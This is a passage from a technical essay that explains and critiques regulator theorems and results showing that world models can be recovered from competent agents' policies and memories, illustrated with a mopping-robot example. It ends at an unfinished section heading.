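H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby preferred it to an average error because it also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

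According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator responds deterministically to the state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. To illustrate the proof with the mopping robot, suppose the floor is equally likely to be dirty or clean and mopping always works.

| | Dirty floor | Clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Mop | ends clean | ends clean |
| Wait | ends dirty | ends clean |

If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to mop a dirty floor, the floor ends up clean three times out of four and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Mopping more often makes a clean floor even more likely. This lowers the entropy, which reaches 0 when the robot always mops a dirty floor. In general, if a regulator can produce either of two outcomes from the same state, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more probable overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces exactly one outcome from each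 state.

The regulator may have several responses to a state that all produce the same outcome. For example, a clean floor stays clean whether the robot mops or waits, so choosing between them by coin toss does not affect the entropy of the outcome. Conant and Ashby count this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Removing it leaves the regulator with a single response to each state.

### A model that contains nothing

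Two optimal robots without randomness remain. One mops only when the floor is dirty, so its action reveals whether the floor was dirty. The other always mops, so its response is a constant function of the state and reveals nothing about the floor. Both robots satisfy the theorem, so both count as "models". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same observation and concludes that it isn't sensible to call a constant regulator a model. Requiring simplicity does not help, because the robot that always mops is simpler.

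The definition is also too loose for regulators that do respond to the state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth points out that a regulator that receives S and simply returns it would count as a model of a very complex system without having worked anything out.

Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. If the robot could also tip mud on the floor, doing so every time would give an entropy of 0. Conant and Ashby exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a regulator that minimises entropy by letting the streets fill with rubbish. Another replied that "good" in the paper means keeping outcomes regular, not bringing about good outcomes. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it weakens the paper's conclusion about the brain, since an animal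 has to stay alive and not just be predictable.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth strengthened the theorem in stages, first by giving the regulator data X instead of the state S itself. If X is detailed enough to determine S, an optimal regulator without needless randomness still responds only to S. It therefore behaves as if it works out the state from X before acting.

He then allowed X to leave some doubt about S, and replaced minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. If U(r, s) is the utility of response r in state s, the best response to data x is the one that maximises

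Σₛ P(s | x) U(r, s).

The data enter this formula only through the posterior P(s | x). Two observations with the same posterior therefore have the same best response, and the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the posterior. Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds for minimum entropy, where the response to one observation affects which outcomes are common and so changes the best response to the others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* addresses that question. The robot that always mops still satisfies this version of the theorem, as it does the earlier ones, and the paper acknowledges that none of them establishes anything about internal structure.

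The last stage, which people call the Gooder Regulator theorem, adds a delay. The regulator sees X and has to compress it into a memory M. Only then does it learn Y, which determines the task, and it chooses R using M and Y alone. The theorem assumes that:

- the regulator maximises expected utility exactly;
- whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, at least one possible task has different best responses for them;
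- M holds no more information than optimal performance requires.

It follows that, for any two observations x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

To simplify the proof, Wentworth assumes there is only one optimal policy. If two observations have different posteriors, some task requires different responses to them. The regulator can respond differently only if its memory differs, so M must take different values for the two observations. If they have the same posterior, the best response is the same for every task. Distinguishing them would use memory for no benefit, so the smallest M takes the same value for both.

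### What the robot can forget

Suppose the floor is equally likely to be dirty or clean one evening. The robot takes a photograph, stores a label overnight, and learns the cost c of mopping in the morning. This cost is usually 0.2 but rises to 0.5 if the battery is low. The photograph shows a stain, a blur or a spotless floor, with probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 if the floor is dirty, and 0.05, 0.25 and 0.7 if it is clean. It also shows whether the curtains are open, which is independent of the floor's state.

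Let q be the posterior probability that the floor is dirty. With the transition probabilities from the original example, mopping is worth 1 − 0.2q − c and waiting is worth 0.9(1 − q). The robot should therefore mop if 0.1 + 0.7q is greater than c.

| Photograph | q | Cost 0.2 | Cost 0.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain, curtains open or closed | 0.93 | Mop | Mop | A |
| Blur, curtains open or closed | 0.50 | Mop | Wait | B |
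| Spotless, curtains open or closed | 0.07 | Wait | Wait | C |

The robot needs only three labels for the six possible photographs. Two photographs that differ only in the curtains have the same posterior, so the smallest memory stores them under the same label.

The example also shows why the tasks have to vary. If the battery were never low, the robot would mop after either a stain or a blur. It could then use one label for both, even though their posteriors are 0.93 and 0.50, and still act optimally without storing the full posterior.

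Wentworth writes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", but this is true only in the sense that M has a different value for each posterior. The label B does not contain the number 0.50. With a worse camera, the three posteriors might be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the same labels would still work. A commenter on the post argued that the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior, not M by itself. This seems right, because someone who knows that the robot mops after B at a cost of 0.2 but waits at 0.5 can infer that q is between 0.14 and 0.57. Knowing what the robot does in more tasks would narrow the range.

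The theorem is therefore a claim about memory. Three labels and an action for each make up a small look-up table, and the proof doesn't require the robot to calculate with probabilities. Wentworth thought it more promising to ask when a regulator's model mirrors the *structure* of the system.

### How much the premises assume

Much of the conclusion depends on the bottleneck, which the theorem assumes rather than derives. In the morning, all the robot's information about the floor has to come through M. If it could look at the floor again, it would not need to store anything from the photograph. Such delays occur in practice. For example, an animal may learn where water is before it is thirsty. Wentworth compares the argument to one in which a bottleneck favours a system that searches for its actions when it needs them.

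Wentworth's version also assumes a causal diagram in which the task is independent of the data and the regulator does not choose which data to collect. A researcher applying the theorem to a neural network must decide which parts to treat as X, M and Y. One natural choice is the training data for X, the trained weights for M and a new input for Y. Wentworth expected that most architectures would fit with some careful setup. Another commenter doubted that training data would ever be varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter, and suggested that a network would store whatever had affected its performance so far.

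Exact optimality is the least realistic premise. Suppose the battery is low on half the mornings, and the robot uses the same label for a blur as for a stain. It will sometimes mop when it should have waited, but this lowers its average score by only about 0.006 from the best possible 0.63. A selection process that allowed a 1% shortfall would keep this robot, even though its memory merges two very different posteriors. Nayebi criticises older regulator theorems for depending on exact optimality, and later results assume a bound on regret instead.

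The premise that M is as small as possible is needed only to show that the robot forgets irrelevant details. Without it, the robot might also remember the curtains, but it would still have to distinguish between different posteriors, and so retain the relevant information.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related theorem with a stronger conclusion. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle in 1976 for linear systems whose rules do not change over time. According to Wonham (2018), perfect regulation using error feedback requires an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives small changes in the system's parameters requires both error feedback and an internal model. Here, an internal model is a part of the controller that reproduces the dynamics of whatever generates the disturbances and target values.

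Heating a draughty room shows what this means. Suppose the draught lowers the temperature by a constant 3 °C, and each unit of heating raises it by 1 °C. If u_t is the heating at time t, the remaining shortfall is e_t = 3 − u_t. A controller that sets u_{t+1} = 0.5e_t settles at a shortfall of 2 °C, because it provides heat only while there is an error. A controller that instead adds half the error to its current output follows

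u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.5e_t.

The shortfall then halves at every step and approaches zero. Once it is zero, the rule becomes u_{t+1} = u_t, the same rule the constant draught follows, so the controller contains a copy of the draught's dynamics. It removes the error without being given the draught's strength in advance, even if the heater is a little weaker than expected.

This principle comes closer to a claim about a regulator's internal structure than anything Conant and Ashby proved, but it covers only perfect regulation. An ordinary on/off thermostat lets the temperature cycle within a range, so the principle does not require it to contain such a copy. Ruffini (2025) also notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the principle requires a copy of the source of the disturbances, not of the room and its heater, and that it needs further assumptions for nonlinear systems.

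Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version. It assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs without responding to what it controls. A controller that must keep correcting for noise violates the second condition. To show that the controller models the environment in particular, the theorem also assumes that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, an assumption that Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify. They also show that the resulting model amounts to a simple kind of belief, which changes over time but never in response to observations, as when a person follows the tides from a timetable without looking at the sea.

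### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes Conant and Ashby's premises as "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings" in a discussion of world models. Other recent work tries to keep the slogan while replacing the premises.

Virgo and colleagues drop the requirement of simplicity and prove a result about every good regulator. Let x be the agent's state and y the environment's, and let G be the set of pairs (x, y) that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set V that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then attribute to the agent, in state x, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

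ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ V}.

Because the system stays in V, these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and observations. The thermostat's beliefs about its room's temperature, described earlier, come from such a set. G can also concern the agent's own condition, so an animal that regulates its body temperature has an interpretation in which it models its surroundings. The theorem covers all regulators because it allows trivial models, such as the doorstop's unchanging belief.

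Ruffini measures regulation by compression. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and let Δ be the amount by which K of the system's output falls when someone switches the regulator on. The information that a world W and a regulator R share is

I(W : R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

Ruffini starts from a prior that favours short programs, and proves that after the output x has been observed, any particular pair has probability

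P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^{I(W : R)} · 2^{−Δ},

where C is a constant. He concludes that a large Δ makes it very unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world. This step seems doubtful, because the bound applies to each pair separately and there are exponentially many pairs. Suppose a machine prints a complicated sequence unless it receives the signal "stop", in which case it prints only zeros. A regulator that always sends "stop" achieves a very large Δ. But its program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits with the machine. Any particular machine of this kind is improbable, but there are so many of them that together they need not be. The constant regulator that troubled Conant and Ashby's theorem is a problem here too.

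*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing a task that no constant response can pass. One of two equally likely challenges occurs, and the final response has to match it. Information about the challenge can reach the response only by passing through a sensor memory and then an action. If the response is wrong with probability ε, where ε is below one half, each link in this chain must carry at least

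1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. A regulator that is always right needs the full bit, and one that is wrong 10% of the time needs at least 0.53 bits. Unlike the Gooder Regulator theorem, this result still has something to say about regulators that make mistakes. However, it shows only how much information the memory must carry about a single binary challenge, and a regulator could meet the requirement with a switch.

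## World models recovered from competent behaviour

A switch is enough for one binary challenge, but it would do badly on a long list of different goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent at enough goals, an outsider can reconstruct its environment's transition probabilities from its policy. This bears on an old dispute about whether capable agents need models. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by perceiving and acting in a loop, without any internal representation. Agents trained without an explicit model have since become very capable, which seems to support him, but the theorem applies to them too.

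### Goals and failure rates

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. As in Nayebi's theorem, it has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and sees the state perfectly, and its history and goal together determine its action. The mopping robot's room qualifies, since mopping can clean the floor and a clean floor left alone eventually gets dirty.

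A simple goal specifies what the agent must bring about and whether it must do so now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put simple goals in sequence as sub-goals, and a goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

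The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

With δ = 0.5, the agent must succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves some goal 10% of the time, 5% is enough. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the agent works or was trained.

### Reading a probability off the robot's choices

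Suppose someone wants to use the robot's policy to find out how often mopping works. They give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can mop now and succeed if at most k of its next 25 moppings of a dirty floor work, or wait now and succeed if more than k of them work.

The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. It then has to keep returning to a dirty floor and mopping it, with no deadline and no influence over the results. Its best chance of success therefore depends only on how many of 25 attempts succeed, each with probability 0.8.

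| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Wait |
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Wait |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Mop |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Mop |

An optimal robot switches from waiting to mopping at k = 20, which gives an estimate of 20/25 = 0.8. If δ = 0.5, the robot can choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 19, 20 or 21, which gives an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84.

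Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces the full table of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model. The procedure reverses planning by deriving a model from a policy and many goals.

### How accurate the recovered model is

A goal with 25 attempts has a depth of 51, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

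|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 when δ = 0 and 0.14 when δ = 0.5. Even very poor performance implies an accurate model if the goals are long enough. An agent with δ = 0.99 need only succeed 1% as often as the best one, but for goals of depth 5,001 its policy still determines P to within 0.10. These are absolute errors, so the agent may know little about rare transitions.

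Richens and colleagues also state that for small δ and large n, the error shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n. This doesn't follow from the formula above, whose error shrinks only like 1/√n even when δ = 0. They derive the two results separately in their appendix. The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which works for every n and δ but is crude. For an optimal agent, it shows only that the switch happens within one standard deviation of the mean number of successes. The switch actually happens at the median, which is always within one success of the mean. The faster rate comes from approximating the number of successes by a normal distribution, which requires many attempts. With 10,000 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the formula gives an error of 0.005 and the normal approximation gives about 0.0003.

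### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. After 10,000 steps, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50, and it levelled off at 0.031. After 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155.

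At every level of training, the agents failed some goals completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the better-trained agents, which suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover a model.

However, these agents already planned with explicit models, which they had learned while exploring. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover an existing model from behaviour. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one. The levelling off is consistent with the procedure recovering the agents' own imperfect models. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. Asking about longer goals can't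 remove this error, because it is in the agent's own model.

A variant of the theorem applies to agents whose choices are nearly optimal according to their own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure then returns that model, including its errors.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal at every one of these goals, its policy doesn't narrow down any single transition probability.

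The proof considers environments where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. A myopic policy can still reveal comparisons between actions. If the robot mops when its goal is a clean floor at the next step, mopping must give at least as high a probability of a clean floor as waiting does. But both probabilities could be near 0, or both near 1.

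### Adapting to a changed environment

An agent may be good at many goals in one environment and still fail when the environment changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps the same utility function while its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability table for each variable given its causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, such as by fixing its value. The agent is told which intervention has occurred and makes one decision.

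Suppose the agent decides optimally after every intervention that changes a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that its decisions then determine the entire causal network upstream of its utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, the recovered probabilities have errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be undetectable. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition that an agent can keep its utility high despite disturbances only if it knows what affects its utility, what affects those influences, and so on.

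A simple case shows how an agent's decisions can reveal the direction of causation. Suppose a kitchen has flies 30% of the time overall, and 90% of the time when there is spilt juice. An agent that can see neither must predict whether there are flies. Someone tells it that they have spilt juice with probability q, and have otherwise removed all the flies. If juice attracts flies, the probability of flies is 0.9q, so an optimal agent starts predicting flies once q exceeds 0.56. If flies cause the spills instead, spilling juice doesn't affect the flies, so their probability is only 0.3q and the agent never predicts them. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.56 can infer that juice attracts flies, and that the probability of flies when juice is spilt is 0.5/0.56, or about 0.9.

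The same kitchen shows why adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose juice and flies can both appear between one step and the next. A transition table gives the probability of each combination, which is all a robot needs to plan for any goal in this kitchen. But the table could be the same whether juice attracts flies or flies cause spills. The robot doesn't need to know which is true unless someone interferes, for example by fitting a fly screen. Richens and colleagues make this argument with two abstract variables. Conversely, Richens and Everitt show that a causal model is enough to find the best policy for any goal defined over its variables.

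The causal theorem also has a large restriction, since it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This is reasonable for a doctor assessing patients' risks on a ward where everyone has just received a new treatment, but it excludes a mopping robot, which changes the floor it cleans. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

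### Interventions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what tends to accompany what, what would happen if someone acted in a certain way, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. A transition table answers second-level questions about the agent's own actions, provided that choosing an action works like an intervention. Nayebi proves that even a perfect table does not, in general, answer third-level questions, which are called *counterfactual*.

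Suppose mopping and sweeping each remove half of all stains. Both methods might work on the same half, or mopping might work on one half and sweeping on the other. If mopping has just failed on a stain, sweeping would also have failed in the first case but would have worked in the second. Both cases produce the same transition table, so a robot can be optimal at every goal of the kind described above without knowing which is true. The exception is a deterministic environment, where knowing what each action does is enough to know what it would have done.

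### Uneven and random agents

Few real agents have a low failure rate on every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore replaces the guarantee over all goals with a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on the goals that test that transition. An agent could then be shown to have an accurate model of mopping but not of waiting. The approach also relies on low failure rates over short goals, whereas the original theorem allows high failure rates over very long ones.

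Nayebi instead averages the regret over all transitions and all values of k, and allows the agent to choose at random. If each goal involves N attempts and the average regret is δ̄, one version of the bound on the average error is

1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. Longer goals reduce the first term but not the second. This makes sense, because an agent could know nothing about a tenth of the transitions and everything about the rest. Its average regret would be at most 0.1, and no number of attempts would reveal what it doesn't know.

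*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the requirement on every goal but also allows the agent to choose randomly. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit the method still works, but with a larger error bound. For an optimal agent, with 25 attempts and P = 0.5, the bound rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

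Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A choice about 25 attempts covers 2²⁵ possible sequences of results, or about 34 million. For deterministic agents, offering two sequences at a time is enough, one with only successes and the other with only failures. For example, if a robot's mopping succeeds at a rate of 0.8, an optimal robot would rather bet on seven successes in a row than on one failure, since 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 is greater than 0.2, but it would not bet on eight, since 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17. These two choices place the success rate between 0.797 and 0.812. As the sequence length n grows, the error shrinks like (log n)/n.

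### When the agent cannot see the state

Cifuentes proves that recovery remains possible under partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. A robot that acts at random will eventually mop a dirty floor 25 times, even if it never knows it has done so. Its chances of success are therefore the same as under full observability, and only its first choice requires any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

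Nayebi uses goals about observations. The agent chooses between betting that a certain observation will follow a certain action and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. For example, a robot with a camera might choose between a bet that its next reading after mopping will be "clean" and a lottery that wins with probability 0.7. The agent's choices across lotteries with different odds reveal how likely the observation is. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimated probability is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

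This method recovers the probabilities of future observations but not those of the hidden transitions that produce them, because different hidden worlds can generate the same observations. The method also qualifies the result about myopic agents, because a bet against a lottery can concern a single step. Even an agent that never looks further ahead may therefore need accurate probabilities if it faces enough different odds.

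### What one optimal policy reveals

All these recovery procedures require an agent that can pursue many goals or place many bets. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a single reward, which depends only on the state. An observer who initially considers every possible transition table equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal, gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. This holds for any non-constant reward, and for discounted, finite-horizon and long-run average rewards.

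The proof uses symmetry. A deterministic policy without memory chooses one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies. If one policy is optimal in some environment, relabelling the actions gives an environment where another policy is optimal. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties between policies have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to one of mⁿ equal regions, which gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

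With two floor states and two actions, this comes to two bits. If mopping carried no penalty, the robot's best policy would be to mop all the time. An observer who knew this policy was optimal would learn that mopping is better than waiting, whether the floor is dirty or clean. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and an optimal policy for one reward gives about 46 bits of information on all of them together.

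The result even applies to an agent that maximises only its next reward, as long as it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents, because the bits can consist entirely of comparisons between actions. The calculation covers only exactly optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal ones to future work.

### From recoverable to contained

The conference proceedings list the recovery paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and another version has "contain" instead of "need". Both words suggest that a world model exists inside the agent, but the proof concerns only the agent's policy.

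A good argument for the stronger wording is that the recovery procedure is the same for every agent and environment, so the transition probabilities it returns must come from the agent's choices. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, often fit a separate tool to each network, which can make it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the tool. Richens and colleagues also point out that a network's internal activity determines its policy, so the information about transitions must be in that activity.

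But the information may be scattered, and the procedure needs many questions to collect it. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. For each one, finding the switch among 25 values of k takes about five questions if the questioner halves the range each time, so the full table takes about 10,000. The questioner then calculates the probabilities from the answers. The agent may be unable to do this itself, and no part of the agent has to store the number 0.8.

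To ask the questions, the questioner also has to know the states and actions already, and the agent has to be able to pursue goals expressed in terms of them. Harwood and colleagues think this class of goals feels unnatural. More importantly, an agent that chooses well between "at most k" and "more than k" for every k is already close to knowing the probability, so the premise already contains much of the conclusion. Checking the premise could also make the theorem unnecessary, because anyone who tested the robot on these goals would watch it mop hundreds of dirty floors and could estimate the success rate by counting.

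The theorem would be more useful if competence at ordinary tasks were enough. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would probably also work, and the two-sequence goals are a step in that direction. For now, to apply the theorem to an agent that has been seen to do well only at ordinary tasks, one must assume that it would also do well at the goals in the proof.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. They also write that the agent must have "learned" the model, which is more than they prove. A look-up table copied from a planner encodes the same model, even though only the planner learned it.

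## What an agent's memory must distinguish

An agent that sees the full state can choose its actions from the current state alone, so the theorems about world models required only its policy, not its internals. With an unreliable camera, the current reading may not be enough. Suppose the mopping robot's camera reads "dirty". If the floor was certainly dirty and the robot has only waited, the floor is still dirty. If the robot has mopped twice, with a reading of "clean" in between, the probability that the floor is dirty is only 0.03. The current reading is the same in both cases, so a robot that acts differently in them must have stored some information from earlier.

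Partial observability also makes it harder to learn about the world from an agent's policy, so Nayebi asks which histories the agent's internal state must distinguish.

### Remembering predictions

An agent can usefully remember the Bayesian posterior over hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposed keeping predictions instead. A *test* is a sequence of actions and a set of observations that might follow, and an agent's *predictive state* is the list of probabilities that its tests will succeed.

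For the mopping robot, let q be the probability that the floor is dirty now. The test "wait, then read 'dirty'" succeeds with probability p = 0.27 + 0.63q. The test "mop, then read 'dirty'" succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.14q, or about 0.14 + 0.22p. A robot that remembers p can therefore predict the second test's result without storing q or its history. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) defines a *core set* as a set of tests whose predictions determine those of all other tests, so an agent can remember these predictions in place of its history. Littman and Sutton show that a system never needs more predictions than its smallest POMDP has hidden states.

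This makes predictive states sufficient for acting well. Nayebi's theorems are about how much of a predictive state an agent needs.

### Two-way bets

Nayebi turns each test into a bet. After some history, the agent bets either that the test will succeed or that it will fail, and then the actions in the test take place. The *margin* m is the distance between the test's probability and one half. If the agent takes the wrong side with probability w, its regret on that bet is

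δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For example, a test with a probability of 0.75 has a margin of 0.25. The right side wins 75% of the time and the wrong side 25%, so the wrong side forfeits two-thirds of the achievable success. On any bet with a margin of at least γ (here a margin, not a discount factor), choosing the wrong side costs at least

c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ),

and c(0.25) = 0.667. Call such bets clear. If an agent's average regret over all bets is 0.05, wrong choices on clear bets can make up at most 0.05/0.667 = 7.5% of all its choices. This limit is looser than it looks. If only half of the bets are clear, the agent could still get 15% of the clear ones wrong.

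Bets of this kind show which side is more likely but not by how much. In a simplified version of Nayebi's counterexample, a sealed box contains a light that is permanently red or permanently blue, and the agent cannot change it. The best side of every bet about future observations is the same whether the probability of red is 0.6 or 0.9. Asking about many observations helped with a biased coin, but it doesn't help here because every later observation repeats the first one. This partly answers a question Cifuentes left open about agents that are optimal only for goals phrased in terms of observations.

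Nayebi's lottery method, described earlier, would distinguish a 0.6 chance of red from a 0.9 chance, but its error bound depends heavily on regret. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.05, the bound allows a typical error of 0.32. Reducing that to 0.1 requires an average regret below 0.004.

Nayebi also uses lotteries to recover the rule for updating predictions after each action and observation. This requires a finite core set, a linear rule and a suitable collection of histories to ask about. Even with two core tests, two actions and two possible observations, the guarantee applies only if the average regret is about 0.6% or less.

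### The cost of merging histories

Nayebi's main theorem about memory is about pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose the agent's memory is the same after both, but some test is clearly likely to succeed after one and clearly likely to fail after the other. Since the agent acts only on its memory and the bet, it must bet on success with the same probability x both times. It is then wrong with probability 1 − x in one case and x in the other, so its error rate averages one half whatever x is.

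Let μ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair and test form a case of this kind. The average regret over pairs is then at least

μ × c(γ) / 2.

The two histories at the start of this section are an example. The test "wait, then read 'dirty'" has a probability of 0.90 after the first and 0.29 after the second. If the robot's memory merges the two histories, the robot can do no better than bet on "dirty" after both. This bet is optimal after the first history but loses 60% of the achievable success after the second, for an average regret of 0.30.

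With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, μ can be at most 0.15. The theorem limits the frequency of mergers that increase regret but does not rule out any particular one. The strength of the result also depends on how often the evaluation tests the agent's memory. If only 10% of cases require opposite clear bets, a regret of 0.05 does not rule out an agent with no memory.

### Regimes and emotions

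One of the corollaries Nayebi derives from this theorem concerns *regimes*, which are hidden conditions that change which bets are best. Suppose that on some days a dog visits the mopping robot's house and dirties the floor before every step. After a reading of "clean" on a floor that has just been thoroughly mopped, the probability that the next reading will be "dirty" is about 0.27 without the dog and 0.90 with it. A robot that bets well must therefore remember whether the dog is there.

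The corollary helps interpret the memory theorem but adds no new constraint on memory. Its proof assumes that opposite clear bets occur only when the regimes differ, then applies the theorem, so the bound on how often memory can merge regimes stays the same.

Nayebi compares these regime-tracking variables with emotions, which also persist and influence many kinds of behaviour. In the paper, this is a claim about functional organisation, not about feelings. In a forum post, Nayebi goes further and writes that agents are "forced to develop" such variables because they cannot process everything at once, but the theorem doesn't assume any limit on processing. Nayebi also suggests in the post that capability may lead to consciousness, but acknowledges that this step is unproved.

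Comparing the robot's record of the dog to an emotion seems too generous. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* describes a framework by Anderson and Adolphs in which emotions are positive or negative, outlast their triggers, vary in intensity, and can each occur in different contexts. Emotional states can also spread from one activity to another. According to research cited in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, flies that repeatedly win or lose fights also change how they cross gaps and explore objects. The robot's record is neither positive nor negative, has no intensity, and has to last only until the next bet that depends on it. The robot could also keep a separate record for each task, so the corollary doesn't require one variable that influences them all, and a calendar of the dog's visits would satisfy it.

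Nayebi cites research on Anthropic's models as support. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponding to 171 emotion words. Strengthening some of these patterns changed which tasks the model preferred and how often it misbehaved. However, the researchers found no evidence that the assistant's emotional state is held in persistent neural activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the model can look back at earlier points. This is compatible with the corollary, since stored text is a form of memory, but it shows that a capable system may not need a persistent emotional variable. Sofroniew and colleagues also explain the patterns differently, proposing that representing a character's emotions helps a model predict human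 writing.

### When two agents' memories match

Nayebi proves that if two agents both have regret approaching zero on the same bets, then under two further assumptions their memories agree up to relabelling, so the state of either memory determines the state of the other. The relabelling can be arbitrarily complicated, so this result alone does not show that the agents share concepts.

One assumption is *minimality*. For a given history, each bet is clearly worth making, clearly worth refusing or too close to call. A minimal memory merges any two histories for which every bet falls in the same category. As with the Gooder Regulator theorem, a robot could have low regret and still remember the curtains, and its memory would then differ from that of a robot that forgot them. Minimality must therefore come from something else, such as a penalty for using storage.

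The other assumption is that whenever two histories differ in this classification, some bet is clearly worth making after one and clearly worth refusing after the other. This can fail even for the mopping robot. Take γ = 0.2 and compare a floor that is certainly dirty with one that is dirty with probability 0.53, as after one mopping and a reading of "dirty". The next reading after waiting will be "dirty" with probability 0.90 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, and only the first is clear. But no test can have a probability of at least 0.7 in one case and at most 0.3 in the other. Every test's probability changes linearly with q, the probability that the floor is dirty, so a change that steep would make it less than 0 or greater than 1 at q = 0.

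If the only test is waiting and then reading "dirty", one robot can merge these two histories while another separates them, and both will have zero regret. Their memories differ even though both are minimal by Nayebi's definition.

### A fork with a hidden rule

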